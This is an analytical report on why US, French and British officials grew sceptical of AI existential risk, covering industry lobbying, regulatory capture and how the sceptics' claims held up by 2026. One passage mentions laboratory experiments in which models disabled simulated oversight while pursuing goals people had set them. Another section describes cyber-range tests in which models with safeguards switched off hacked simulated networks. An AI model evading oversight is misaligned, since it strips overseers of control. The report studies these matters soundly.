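The most developed argument from a senior official was a long statement that Sacks posted on X on 9 August 2025, two and a half weeks after the Action Plan came out. Sacks had been a technology investor and podcast host before he joined the White House. Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) describes his main point as the claim that competition between AI models was spreading power around. Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025), a post on an economics blog, endorses the statement and reprints it in full.

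Sacks wrote that the "Doomer narratives were wrong" because they depended on a rapid take-off, in which the leading AI model uses its intelligence to improve itself, pulls far ahead of its rivals and quickly becomes superintelligent. He instead saw the best models scoring similarly on standard tests, companies repeatedly overtaking each other, and models developing different strengths, for example in coding or mathematics.

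This made him hopeful about how power would be distributed. Five large American companies were competing at the frontier, and cheaper open models offered most of the same abilities. Quoting the investor Balaji Srinivasan, he expected a balance between many groups of humans and AIs, with no single AI dominating everyone. He thought the most likely dystopia was an alliance of large companies and the state that used AI to censor and control people. Competition made such an alliance harder to form, so he was as worried about one company winning as many safety researchers are, though for a different reason.

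Sacks also argued that AI models were "still at zero in terms of setting their own objective function", meaning that they did not choose their own goals. He said people had to give them context, prompt them heavily and check the results. He thought this made predictions of mass unemployment as overblown as those about AGI. But he cautioned that the race was "highly dynamic so this could change", and that the competition was not guaranteed to last.

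This argument is better than any in the orders or the Action Plan because it is based on a prediction that was checked against events. Anyone who had expected one company to be far ahead by the summer of 2025 was wrong. The blogger, who was pleased with OpenAI's newly released GPT-5, agreed that the model was evidence against the more extreme forecasts, both destructive and utopian.

But the evidence is weaker against a take-off that has not started yet. If rapid self-improvement becomes possible only when AI can do most of the work of AI researchers, then until that point companies with similar chips, methods and staff would produce similar models, whether or not a take-off was coming. The similarity of their models in 2025 shows that no take-off had happened by then, as Sacks said, but people who predicted a later take-off could have expected that similarity as much as people who predicted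 none.

Many people's worries about existential risk also do not depend on the scenario he rejected. Stuart Russell had told the Lords that many simple systems could together do enormous damage without any of them being superintelligent. A balance of power protects people only if each group can control its own AI. If all the leading companies train their models in similar ways, the models could share faults. Competition could even add to the danger, since a company with close rivals has less time for testing.

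His point about goals is more directly relevant to loss of control, since a system that has no goals of its own has no motive to seize power. But the models that disabled simulated oversight in laboratory experiments were pursuing goals that people had given them. Human control over a model's task is therefore only partly reassuring, because the model can still carry it out in harmful ways.

By November, Sacks had turned from disputing the forecasts to criticizing the people who made them. According to Roytburg (2025), in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*, he blamed public hostility to AI on a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex", and the article's headline puts the funding at a billion dollars. Donors do pay for research and campaigns on AI risk. But Sacks's claim, like Vance's remarks in Paris about who benefits from regulation, is about motives and adds nothing to his August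 argument.

Sacks's argument also came too late to explain what the administration had done. By August, Trump had revoked Biden's order, Lutnick had renamed the institute and the White House had published its plan. Sacks may have held similar views in January, but the model releases he cited as evidence were recent.

### Censorship, ideology and the previous president

Domestic politics best explains the timing. Trump revoked the AI order within hours of taking office, along with 77 other measures on subjects from drug prices to the Arctic. The White House's fact sheet described this as "fulfilling his promise". The International AI Safety Report was not published until nine days later, and no official cited any other new study.

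Republicans had also objected to Biden's approach before Trump took office. Bloomberg Government's *Government AI Hub With Bipartisan Backers Braces for Trump*, written between the election and the inauguration, describes Senator Ted Cruz as a vocal critic of Biden's order. It also reports that Vance had told a Senate hearing too much regulation would help only established technology companies.

The administration's statements suggest that it disliked the word "safety" partly because of its association with content moderation. Social media companies call the teams that remove harmful posts "trust and safety" teams, and many Republicans believe that these teams censored conservatives. In August, Sacks warned that "Trust & Safety" could be "weaponized into government censorship and control". When Lutnick spoke of censorship, he was probably thinking of what chatbots are allowed to say, not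 whether they could escape human control.

Britain made a partly comparable change in February 2025, when its government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government announced at the same time that the institute would no longer work on bias or disinformation, Fortune reported. In both countries, "safety" had come to cover controversial questions about speech as well as the dangers of very capable AI, so a politician who wanted to drop the speech questions could easily drop the word used for those dangers too.

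Industrial policy is the main rival explanation, and the administration stated it openly. Trump's January order made AI dominance the goal of US policy, and the Action Plan's three signatories wrote that the country needed to "Build, Baby, Build!" A government with that goal might have revoked Biden's order even if a Republican had issued it.

Industrial policy could explain why the government stopped requiring companies to report on their models, since the reports took time or money to produce. It is a weaker explanation for deleting "AI fairness" from a list of research skills, or climate change from a guide to managing risks, because those deletions save companies almost nothing. Domestic politics easily explains them and probably accounts for most of the change in language. It could also explain the end of the reporting requirement.

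Tests for hacking and weapons survived at the institute Biden had founded, so the administration was not only trying to erase his work. The tests had military value and supporters in both parties, and industry groups representing Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic were lobbying Congress to make the institute permanent.

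## Company interests and lobbying around the sceptical positions

The companies that wanted the US government to keep its AI testing institute also lobbied against binding rules for their models. In France, two co-founders of the AI developer Mistral sat on the commission that told the president there was no need to be afraid of AI. At least some of this probably affected what governments said. But a company can win weaker rules without convincing anyone that existential risk is small, and officials can arrive at the same opinion as a company independently.

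In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues define regulatory capture as policy that both goes against the public interest and results from industry's influence on policymakers. Under this definition, a policy that companies lobbied for isn't capture if it serves the public interest.

The first condition for capture is harm to the public. Whether a government harms the public by ignoring existential risk depends on how large the risk is, so anyone unsure about the risk should also be unsure whether capture has occurred. Company influence is easier to investigate because lobbying, shareholdings and donations leave records.

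### The members of the French commission

Varoquaux named all fifteen members on the slide where he counted eight technology executives. Four members had ties to companies that develop large AI models. Arthur Mensch was co-founder and chief executive of Mistral, and he was still chief executive when he testified to the Assemblée nationale in May 2026. Cédric O, a former minister, also co-founded Mistral. Yann LeCun was chief AI scientist at Meta, and Joëlle Barral was a research director at Google. Other executives, such as Luc Julia of the carmaker Renault, worked for companies that mainly use AI in their products. The members from outside business included Franca Salis-Madinier, a trade unionist, and Alexandra Bensamoun, a law professor.

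O's position was the most unusual. The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 45* (2026), the record of a hearing at which he testified under oath, sets out his career. He advised the president and prime minister on the digital economy from 2017, then served as the minister responsible for it until May 2022. In April 2023 he became a co-founder and shareholder of Mistral through his consulting company, and he advised Mistral on public affairs until February 2024. He was therefore advising both the French state on AI and Mistral on how to deal with governments for almost all of the commission's work, which began in September 2023.

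The French Artificial Intelligence Commission recommended a €10 billion investment fund for AI, a tax credit for training models and public guarantees for new computing centres. Mistral, the company of two commission members, trains models and needs both money and computing power, so it could expect to benefit from these measures. Pause IA raised the members' conflicts of interest in its counter-report.

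The members had a less direct financial interest in the passage on extinction. A statement that today's AI will not end humanity could make strict rules for large models seem less necessary, and the EU was deciding on those rules while the commission was at work.

Some of the commission's other proposals went against the interests of its members' employers. It called for binding global standards for AI systems, and wanted everyone who invests in computing power to offer 1% of it to developing countries. Google and Meta would have had to give up more than almost anyone else. The two companies also did not share a position on extinction risk, since of their leaders only Google DeepMind's head had signed the statement about it.

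Eight months after the commission, the French parliament's science office reached a similar verdict, which is the best reason to doubt that company executives produced the commission's. The three politicians who wrote the office's report had heard company opinion, since they interviewed LeCun, but none of them worked for Mistral, Meta or Google. A commission without any executives might well have written the same passage.

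### Mistral and the EU's AI Act

The European Commission first designed the AI Act to regulate uses of AI, with strict rules for products such as hiring software and few or none for spam filters. After ChatGPT appeared, legislators wanted rules for the underlying models too. People then called these foundation models, because a developer trains one and other companies build many products on it. The European Parliament voted for such rules in June 2023. In November the French, German and Italian governments jointly opposed them. They argued that the risk lies in how people use AI and not in the technology itself, and proposed codes of conduct for foundation model developers instead.

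Two of the experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed independently brought up O's part in this. They described a former official, known as a critic of the technology industry, who had co-founded Mistral and then lobbied for a provision that would have exempted it. Another interviewee said companies tried to weaken the Act by seeking a broad exemption for open-source models and a higher threshold of computing power, so that fewer models would count as advanced. Both changes would have suited Mistral, which released some of its models openly and had far less computing power than its American rivals.

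At the hearing in May 2026, O said that he considered the original Act broadly satisfactory. He said the European Commission "woke up" after what he called Elon Musk's letter on the systemic risks of AI, apparently the pause letter of March 2023, which Musk had signed. According to O, the Commission then decided that it urgently had to regulate large models, so Europe was regulating a technology rather than its uses for the first time. He borrowed an example from Luc Julia, his former colleague on the French commission, who had pointed out that no law regulates hammers, although the law forbids hitting people with them.

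Cyrielle Chatelain, the deputy leading the inquiry, answered that a hammer does not decide where to strike. She was referring to the algorithms that choose what people see online, but her reply applies even better to loss of control, where the fear is that an AI system will do harm that none of its users intended. A law that covers only how AI is used would do little to address such harm.

O also told the deputies that developers must seek authorisation once they train a model with more than a certain amount of computing power. The Act requires them to notify the European Commission and to assess and reduce serious risks, but not to seek authorisation. His mistake made the rule sound much stricter than it is, though he may have misremembered, since he said several times that he no longer had the details in mind.

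Chatelain then asked whether his position had changed between his time in government and his time at Mistral, as she had understood. This point matters most for judging his motives. He replied that it had not changed "one iota" and offered to send her quotations. He added that legislators had introduced the disputed rules only in September 2023, more than a year after he left office. If so, he may have made no statement about those rules while he was a minister. The Parliament's vote in June shows that the argument over models had started earlier than he said, though still after he had joined Mistral.

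His record does show a consistent principle. As a minister he completed the negotiations on the EU's two main laws on online platforms, which place the heaviest duties on the largest companies. He told the deputies he would also accept strong obligations for AI companies with very many users or with products in risky fields, and that he objected only to rules triggered by a model's power. But this principle also suits French industry very well, since most of the largest platforms are American and Mistral is French.

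One of O's remarks is hard to explain by self-interest. He now runs a company that sells educational AI products to parents, and he said the EU's rules for high-risk uses, including uses that affect children, were not good for his business. He still regretted that the EU was postponing them. The deputies did not ask him about his seat on the French commission.

The campaign against the rules for models succeeded only in part. The final Act sets duties for all general-purpose models and adds more for the most powerful, but it exempts open models below that level from some of them. Lobbying by national champions can't fully explain the three governments' joint position. Germany had Aleph Alpha, but Italy had no comparable company. The governments also didn't need to take a view on extinction, since the Act had been based from the start on the argument that law should regulate uses of AI.

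### What American companies asked for

The White House invited ideas for its AI Action Plan from 6 February to 15 March 2025 and published 10,068 responses. Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025), in *The People Have Spoken*, read 45 of them closely and used a language model to sort all the responses by type of organisation and outlook. They removed 485 as off-topic, unserious or too vague, and counted 16 from large technology companies, 249 from smaller ones and venture capital firms, and 9,318 from everyone else.

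These counts are a poor measure of public opinion, because "everyone else" includes PepsiCo, JPMorgan Chase and business lobbies as well as private citizens. The sorting by outlook is also rough. In a trial, models from OpenAI and Google agreed on an organisation's type about 99% of the time, but on its outlook only about 85%. Carvão is a former IBM executive and invests in start-ups, which he discloses. The study is most useful for its quotations from the companies, which readers can compare with the plan the White House published in July.

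| Submission | What it asked for | What the Action Plan did |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Voluntary testing through one government office; protection from state AI laws | Kept voluntary testing; told agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding funds, but did not override state laws |
| Google | Federal law to override state laws affecting frontier models | The same limited pressure on states |
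| Meta | Support for open models and no export controls on them | Encouraged open models |
| Anthropic | Keep the AI Safety Institute; compulsory tests if models prove to be a critical security risk; stricter export controls on chips | Kept the institute under a new name; proposed tighter enforcement of chip controls; no compulsory tests |
| Andreessen Horowitz | No "onerous regulatory hoops based on speculative fear" | Promised to remove "red tape", but kept tests for hacking and weapons risks |

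Andreessen Horowitz, which has many AI investments, came closest to asking the government to discount existential risk, since officials who may act only on harms that have already happened can never act on extinction. The Commerce Department's later instruction that CAISI concentrate on "demonstrable risks" was similar, but it was worded differently and applied only to a testing office.

Of the companies' requests, one from OpenAI most closely matches a later government decision. OpenAI (2025) suggested "reimagining the US AI Safety Institute" as a single "front door" to the federal government, under the Commerce Department. The institute would work with companies on a voluntary basis and check foreign models for back doors. Less than three months later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave the renamed institute both tasks and made it the industry's main point of contact in government.

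OpenAI may well have influenced that design. However, OpenAI and Anthropic were the two developers that already had voluntary agreements with the institute, so they were partly asking to keep what they had. OpenAI also wanted the government to keep studying the security risks of frontier models. It was asking for light oversight, which a government could grant without becoming more sceptical about the dangers.

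The companies got much less than they wanted on state laws. OpenAI counted 781 AI bills that state legislators had introduced that year and asked for relief from them, though it acknowledged in a footnote that only Congress could override state laws. TechTarget quoted a similar complaint from Google about a "chaotic patchwork" of state rules. OpenAI also wanted the government to protect its freedom to train models on copyrighted works, but the Action Plan does not mention copyright.

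Officials also had plans of their own. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, found that the White House went further than the commenters had suggested on permits for data centres and chip factories, partly by cutting environmental rules. Anthropic, the most safety-minded of the five, wrote after the plan appeared that many of its recommendations reflected those in the company's submission, Anthropic (2025), though it still wanted strict export controls and transparency standards. Because companies that disagree about risk could all find their requests in the plan, it is difficult to argue that the sceptical ones dictated it.

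In a statement published by the AI Now Institute, a coalition of more than 90 labour, consumer and environmental groups alleged that "Big Tech interests" had written the Action Plan. It did so before the White House released the plan, so it could not have compared the plan with what companies had asked for. Fortune (2025) reported that Amba Kak, one of the institute's directors, expected the plan to come "straight from Big Tech's mouth". Her prediction was about right on data centres and open models, but wrong on copyright.

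### Lobbyists and campaign money

Eight of the largest technology companies had spent a combined $36 million on lobbying in 2025 by the time the Action Plan came out, according to figures from the non-profit Issue One, reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Meta spent the most, $13.8 million, and had 86 lobbyists. OpenAI had increased its spending by 44% compared with the same period in 2024, and the chipmaker Nvidia by 388%. Companies also lobby about taxes, trade and child safety, so only some of this spending was on AI, and very little can have been on extinction risk.

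Companies also have far more lobbyists than their potential opponents. Wei and colleagues cite a count showing that the number of lobbyists working on AI in the United States more than doubled in 2023, with industry hiring 85% of them. That year, 77% of senior European Commission members' registered meetings on AI were with industry. Officials who hear mainly from companies could conclude that few people worry about extreme risks, even if no lobbyist mentions the subject.

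Campaign money became important later. Much of it goes through super PACs, which can spend unlimited amounts on American elections but cannot give money to candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 midterm cycle, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The largest network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and national AI rules that would override state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave it $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife are also among the main donors.

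A rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, gave the network $1 million. Anthropic itself gave millions to a non-profit associated with the network, on condition that nobody used the money for elections.

The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had co-written a state law on AI safety and was running for Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him in the June Democratic primary, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. In South Carolina, groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on a Republican Senate candidate who also lost. By October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was saying that AI money in politics was clearly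 not working.

This was partly because voters had turned against the industry. Sledge calculated shortly before the election that only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. The campaign experts he interviewed thought the funds had realised how unpopular AI was. On election day, according to Stan, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures.

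Leading the Future started in August 2025, after the Action Plan, so its spending cannot have caused the American turn away from safety language. It pursued a national law to override state laws, which the companies had failed to get from the plan.

Donations made before the 2024 election are more relevant to Trump's decisions. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, note that Elon Musk gave $250 million to groups supporting Trump. Musk had signed the pause letter and warned for years that AI could destroy humanity, so if Trump had wanted to please his biggest donor on this subject, he would have had some reason to take existential risk seriously. Birhane and colleagues also list gifts of $1 million each from Amazon, Google, Meta and Apple as campaign contributions, but those gifts went to Trump's inauguration fund after he had won.

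At a rally in Iowa in December 2023, Trump also promised to cancel Biden's AI order, which he linked to the censorship of Americans. This was more than a year before the White House asked companies for their views. Companies could have influenced him before then, but he made the promise in the language of his party's campaign against content moderation.

### How companies shape what officials think

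Companies may influence AI policy mainly in ways that are harder to count than donations and lobbying budgets. Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with policy experts in January and February 2024. They spoke to a current and a former congressional staffer, academics, and staff of think tanks and advocacy groups in the United States, the EU and Britain, but approached nobody who worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. They showed the experts a table of possible kinds of influence and asked which ones mattered most.

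The experts named agenda-setting, which means influencing which problems and solutions policymakers consider, in 15 of the 17 interviews. They named direct advocacy in 13, influence through universities in ten, control over information in nine, and donations and gifts in only four. Most interviewees feared that industry would bring about weak rules or none, but most also thought that companies had not captured American AI policy at the time.

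Some of the experts' examples of agenda-setting resemble the positions of sceptical governments. Companies told policymakers that regulation would mean losing the race with China, or presented safety and innovation as opposites. They also pushed for rules on individual uses of AI instead of rules on general-purpose systems, as France, Germany and Italy had done over the AI Act.

Seven interviews also covered the influence people in the industry have because officials admire them or trust their technical knowledge. One expert had heard executives argue that the people who build AI are not worried about its risks because they understand how it works. This was untrue as a general claim, as the extinction statement had shown the year before, but an official who cannot judge the technical arguments might find it persuasive.

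These numbers show how many experts mentioned each kind of influence, not how often it changed a decision. Showing people a table of possibilities also makes them more likely to mention what is in it. The interviews took place a year before Trump returned to office, so the experts' view that companies had not captured US policy does not cover his second administration.

Birhane and colleagues listed 27 ways in which companies can capture regulation and looked for them in 100 news articles, 75 of which came from Reuters. They found 249 instances. The most common justifications were that regulation stifles innovation, that it is red tape, and that the national interest requires less of it. All three also appear in the Action Plan. However, an official who honestly believes that a rule is wasteful will also call it red tape, and Birhane and colleagues state that they did not try to measure how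 much capture occurs.

The most common arguments for weak rules are about growth and national strength, not how likely AI is to kill everyone. This finding suggests that a company may be able to get what it wants by directing ministers' attention to those subjects, with little need to persuade them that existential risk is negligible.

### The charge that warnings are lobbying

Sceptics make a similar accusation against people who warn about extinction, as Vance did in Paris against companies that ask for safety rules. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that established companies often want regulation because it keeps new competitors out. A large AI developer can afford lawyers, tests and licences that would ruin a start-up, so it might exaggerate the danger to get rules that only it could follow.

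*Law Proofing the Future*, a 2026 legal paper, warns that legislators who hurry to protect people from perceived technological threats must rely on the expertise of others, mostly the dominant companies. Those companies can then shape the rules in their own favour, even if the original fear was sincere and nobody lied.

A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want to turn their existing practices into law so that competitors have to bear the same costs. Anthropic fits that description fairly well, since it asked for mandatory tests of a kind it already ran. It also wanted strict controls on chip exports, which would hold back its Chinese rivals. Companies can also influence regulation by publishing their own safety policies, which give officials a ready-made standard that the companies already meet.

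The evidence that leading companies have sought rules to keep out competitors is thin. The subject came up in only three of the 17 interviews, and two of those experts doubted the claim. One pointed out that small companies cannot compete anyway when training a model costs a billion dollars. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also says that technology companies have seldom lobbied for such barriers in recent decades. The statement is more credible because its author, Dean Ball, opposes a central AI regulator and could have used the accusation to support his case.

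OpenAI's behaviour is also hard to reconcile with the charge. In May 2023 Sam Altman proposed to the US Senate that the government should license the most powerful models, and two weeks later he signed the extinction statement. If this was a plan to obtain strict rules, OpenAI had dropped it by March 2025, when it was asking for voluntary cooperation and for protection from state laws on the safety of frontier models. Its president then helped to fund the network that campaigned against stricter regulation. OpenAI thus ended up on the same side as Andreessen Horowitz on binding rules.

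A different suspicion is that frightening claims serve as advertising, because a machine powerful enough to end humanity must also be powerful enough to make money. This is harder to refute, since a company can benefit from the publicity while opposing regulation. It may explain some of what executives say, but it doesn't explain why academics such as Bengio agree with them, or why Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers.

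Accusing others of regulatory capture can be a form of lobbying. Wei and colleagues doubt the sincerity of some companies that complain of capture when the complaint seems to serve their interests. Their examples include Andreessen Horowitz, which the Lords committee had cited. A firm that invests in many start-ups gains if governments see safety rules as a scheme by bigger companies.

### Telling influence from agreement

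OpenAI's submission to the consultation repeated language the US government had already used. Trump's order of January 2025 came before the consultation, and the submission opened by quoting that order and then Vance's speech in Paris. Chatelain mentioned at O's hearing that Meredith Whittaker, who runs the messaging service Signal, had described this as normal behaviour. Whittaker had told the deputies that when power changes hands in Washington, technology companies dismiss many of their public relations staff and adopt the new government's line.

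Shared wording is useful evidence of lobbying only if the wording is unusual. OpenAI, Google and the investment firm General Catalyst all complained about a "patchwork" of state laws, but so do opponents of state regulation in many other industries. A shared mistake would be much stronger evidence. If a French official document had described the AI Act's notification rule as a system of authorisation, as Cédric O did, it would be reasonable to ask who had briefed the officials. Such checks are harder in the American case because the White House asked everyone who responded to its consultation to let it reuse their text without attribution. OpenAI's submission includes that permission on its first page.

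The most informative evidence is what people thought before they had anything to gain. Dean Ball published his case against a central regulator in April 2025, around the time he joined the White House, where he helped to draft the Action Plan. He already opposed such a regulator, so no company needed to persuade him. What people think after leaving a company is also informative. LeCun has left Meta and, according to O, raised about €1 billion for a new company in the spring of 2026. If he still thinks the fear of extinction is misplaced, Meta's interests were probably not the reason, although he now has a commercial interest in the new company.

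Sacks had been an investor like Andreessen, but Fortune reported that he called himself a "techno-realist" and placed himself between Andreessen's camp and people who wanted more regulation. He said on his podcast that trying to stop technology was like ordering the tides to stop. He could have picked up this attitude over years among investors and founders without any of them lobbying him.

Even when someone has honestly held an opinion for years, companies and governments can exert influence by choosing whom to support. The former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that companies often fund academics who already agree with them, which is easier than paying people to change their minds. Similarly, the French government appointed executives to its commission whose companies wanted investment and light rules, though they may all have given sincere advice. Drafts of the commission's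 chapter on existential risk would help show whether these members shaped it, particularly if the drafts recorded who wrote the passage and whether any member asked for a different one.

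## How the sceptics' factual claims have held up

People with a commercial interest in a claim can still be right about it, so the motives behind official scepticism do not show whether it was correct. Several sceptics made testable factual claims, and by December 2026 there was enough evidence to check most of them.

| Claim | Made by | Verdict in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Today's AI will not end humanity | French commission, March 2024 | Upheld, for the AI of 2024 |
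| Generative AI makes weapons no easier to produce than an online search does | French commission | Still open |
| Nothing suggests that AI will permanently favour cybercriminals over defenders | French commission | Refuted as a description of the evidence; the forecast is close to untestable |
| Machines will overtake people gradually | French commission | Still open, and untestable without a definition of "gradually" |
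| There is no evidence that AI could escape human control | Bouverot, early 2025 | Refuted if she meant any evidence at all; upheld if she meant a demonstration |
| No existential disaster within three years (almost certain) | House of Lords committee, February 2024 | On course to be upheld in February 2027 |
| No existential disaster within ten years (highly likely) | House of Lords committee | Still open until 2034 |
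| No catastrophe within three years (likely) | House of Lords committee | On course to be upheld |
| No AI company is pulling far ahead of the others | David Sacks, August 2025 | Upheld so far in computer security |

Some claims get two verdicts because their wording allows two readings, or because they combine a description of the evidence with a forecast.

### Help with making weapons

The French commission based its claim about weapons on RAND's experiment with the chatbots of summer 2023. That experiment is too old to settle what the models of 2026 can do, and other evidence was already available when the commission reported. A month earlier, the House of Lords committee (2024) had cited research from June 2023 which found that language models could identify pathogens capable of causing a pandemic, explain how to engineer them and suggest suppliers unlikely to raise the alarm. The committee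 added that an attacker would still need some expertise, the right materials and probably sophisticated facilities.

The two findings are compatible, because a chatbot can give a frightening answer without helping much if a few searches would turn up the same information. But the commission cited only the reassuring finding.

In February 2025 Bengio told an audience in Paris that "proof is steadily appearing" of additional risks such as biological attacks, according to The Sun Malaysia's *International report warns against loss of control over AI*. Three months later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections against misuse for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The company could no longer rule out that the model was dangerous enough to need them, though it had not established that it was. Bengio and colleagues reported in early 2026 that several developers had added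 safeguards during 2025 for similar reasons.

These decisions count somewhat against the commission's claim. Extra safeguards cost money and sometimes block legitimate biologists, so a company has little reason to add them for a danger it considers imaginary. But a company may add safeguards because it cannot rule out a danger, even if it has not found one, and companies also like to look responsible.

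A beginner who uses a public model with working safeguards may get much less help than the model could give. But the commission's claim covered generative AI in general, including open models. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* points out that safeguards on open models are easy to bypass because nobody controls access to the models.

A good test of the claim would compare how far two groups of beginners got in a laboratory, one using a current model with its safeguards off and the other using only the internet. Both would work with harmless substitutes for anything dangerous. RAND scored only written plans, but a beginner's main obstacle may be the manual skills of laboratory work. The commission's evidence for the claim is out of date, but the claim remains open until there are such laboratory results for the latest models.

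### Hackers and the people who stop them

The commission also wrote that there was "nothing to suggest" that AI would permanently change the balance of power between cybercriminals and those who protect the public, "provided the latter are able to seize these technologies".

The best public measurements of AI hacking come from the UK's AI Security Institute. It builds "cyber ranges", simulated company networks in which a model starts with some access and must exploit a chain of weaknesses to reach a target. In April 2026 the institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second to finish one of these simulations, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

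The institute then built harder ranges with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls, and its designers did not deliberately leave a way in. On 1 December, the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that two OpenAI models had broken into the range without human help. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing.

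The conditions favoured the attacker. The AI Security Institute had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, nobody was defending the network, and a mistake in the setup gave the models a head start. The institute had noted in an earlier account of its ranges that models are also not penalised for setting off alerts. A real security team might have noticed an intruder within those five hours.

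Tests on real products gave a less one-sided result. Irregular, a company that measures the hacking skills of AI models, challenged GPT-6 Astra to find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, at least double GPT-5.6 Sol's 14%, 15% and 17%. Neither model solved a challenge in the top "Elite" category.

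GPT-6 Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated "Critical" for cybersecurity. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026), the rating means that, with suitable tools and access, the model can find unknown weaknesses in several well-protected systems and exploit them without a person directing each step. In response, OpenAI isolated the model more strictly and encrypted its stored copies.

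There is less evidence about defenders. In September, Dave Chismon, a senior official at the NCSC, argued that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. Martin (2026) reported his warning in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, but also noted that software makers had been issuing security fixes at record rates since June and that nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks.

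The rise came soon afterwards. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that on 24 November the NCSC said it had observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers were combining security-testing software with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. One of these tools, Artex, was reportedly used in an attack on the European Commission. But the NCSC found that the attackers exploited no new weaknesses and that the tools gave them no ability a typical attacker lacked. AI was making familiar attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, which mostly hurt organisations that had neglected basic precautions.

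Defenders may also have less time to prepare than before. The Decoder reports that open models now trail the best closed ones in hacking by four to seven months, down from six to ten. If that gap holds, a skill that appears in a closed model with safeguards could be available to anyone within months. The AI Security Institute cautioned that its measurements do not predict whether open models will match the more recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

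AI helps defenders too. When AI agents broke into the software platform Hugging Face in July, the company detected and analysed the intrusion "largely with AI of our own", according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026), by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and the National Cyber Security Centre, describes how the British government has been testing frontier models in its own defences, because it can learn little from simulations about how well they work on real networks. In the long run defenders could even gain the advantage, since fixing a flaw protects everyone who installs the fix, and developers can use AI to look for flaws before they release a product.

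The evidence in 2026 therefore refutes the commission's "nothing to suggest", although the statement was more reasonable in 2024. One bad autumn cannot refute the commission's forecast, which is about a permanent change. The forecast also depends on defenders seizing the technology. That condition was good advice, but it makes the forecast almost impossible to test, because the commission could always blame even a long defeat on defenders' failure to meet it.

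### Has progress been gradual?

The commission expected machines to overtake people gradually. One relevant measure is the AI Security Institute's estimate of a model's "time horizon", the length of the hacking tasks it can complete alone, measured by the time a human expert would need.

In November 2025 the institute estimated that this horizon was doubling every eight months. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that by February 2026 the institute had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, for tasks that models complete 80% of the time. Over two years, the first rate would multiply the horizon by eight and the second by about 34.

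Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then "substantially exceeded" even the faster trend. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* says it was unclear whether this was a new trend or a single jump. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, however, described the abilities of frontier models as remaining "on trend" in *The AI Security Landscape*, although Mythos had just become the first model to complete every task in CyBench, a widely used test of hacking skill. The NCSC used the opposite language about the Zero Energy results in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

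Both descriptions can be accurate, because steady improvement in a skill can produce sudden success at a long task. Suppose an attack requires 20 steps and fails if any step fails. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time will complete about 1% of attacks (0.8^20). A model that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete about 82%. These figures are invented, and real attackers can often retry a failed step, but the example shows how one model could fail every run on Zero Energy and a somewhat better one could pass every run.

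The commission's forecast was reassuring only if gradual progress gives people time to react. A government that watched only whether models could break into a hardened network would have seen nothing until they could do it reliably, whereas watching the individual steps would have given it more warning. But even the AI Security Institute, which was watching closely, had to revise its estimate of how fast models were improving, and new models then exceeded the revised estimate.

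The commission did not define "gradually", so any series of improvements short of an overnight leap could fit its forecast. Nothing by December 2026 looked like an overnight leap to superiority in everything, and in that sense the forecast has held up. The evidence also supports David Sacks's 2025 argument that competing companies kept catching up with each other. GPT-5.5 completed a full attack simulation soon after Mythos Preview did, and the institute concluded that the gains were not limited to one family of models.

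### What was known about control before the Paris summit

Shortly before the February 2025 summit, Bouverot said there was no evidence "today" that AI could escape human control. A fair assessment of that claim depends on what researchers had published by then.

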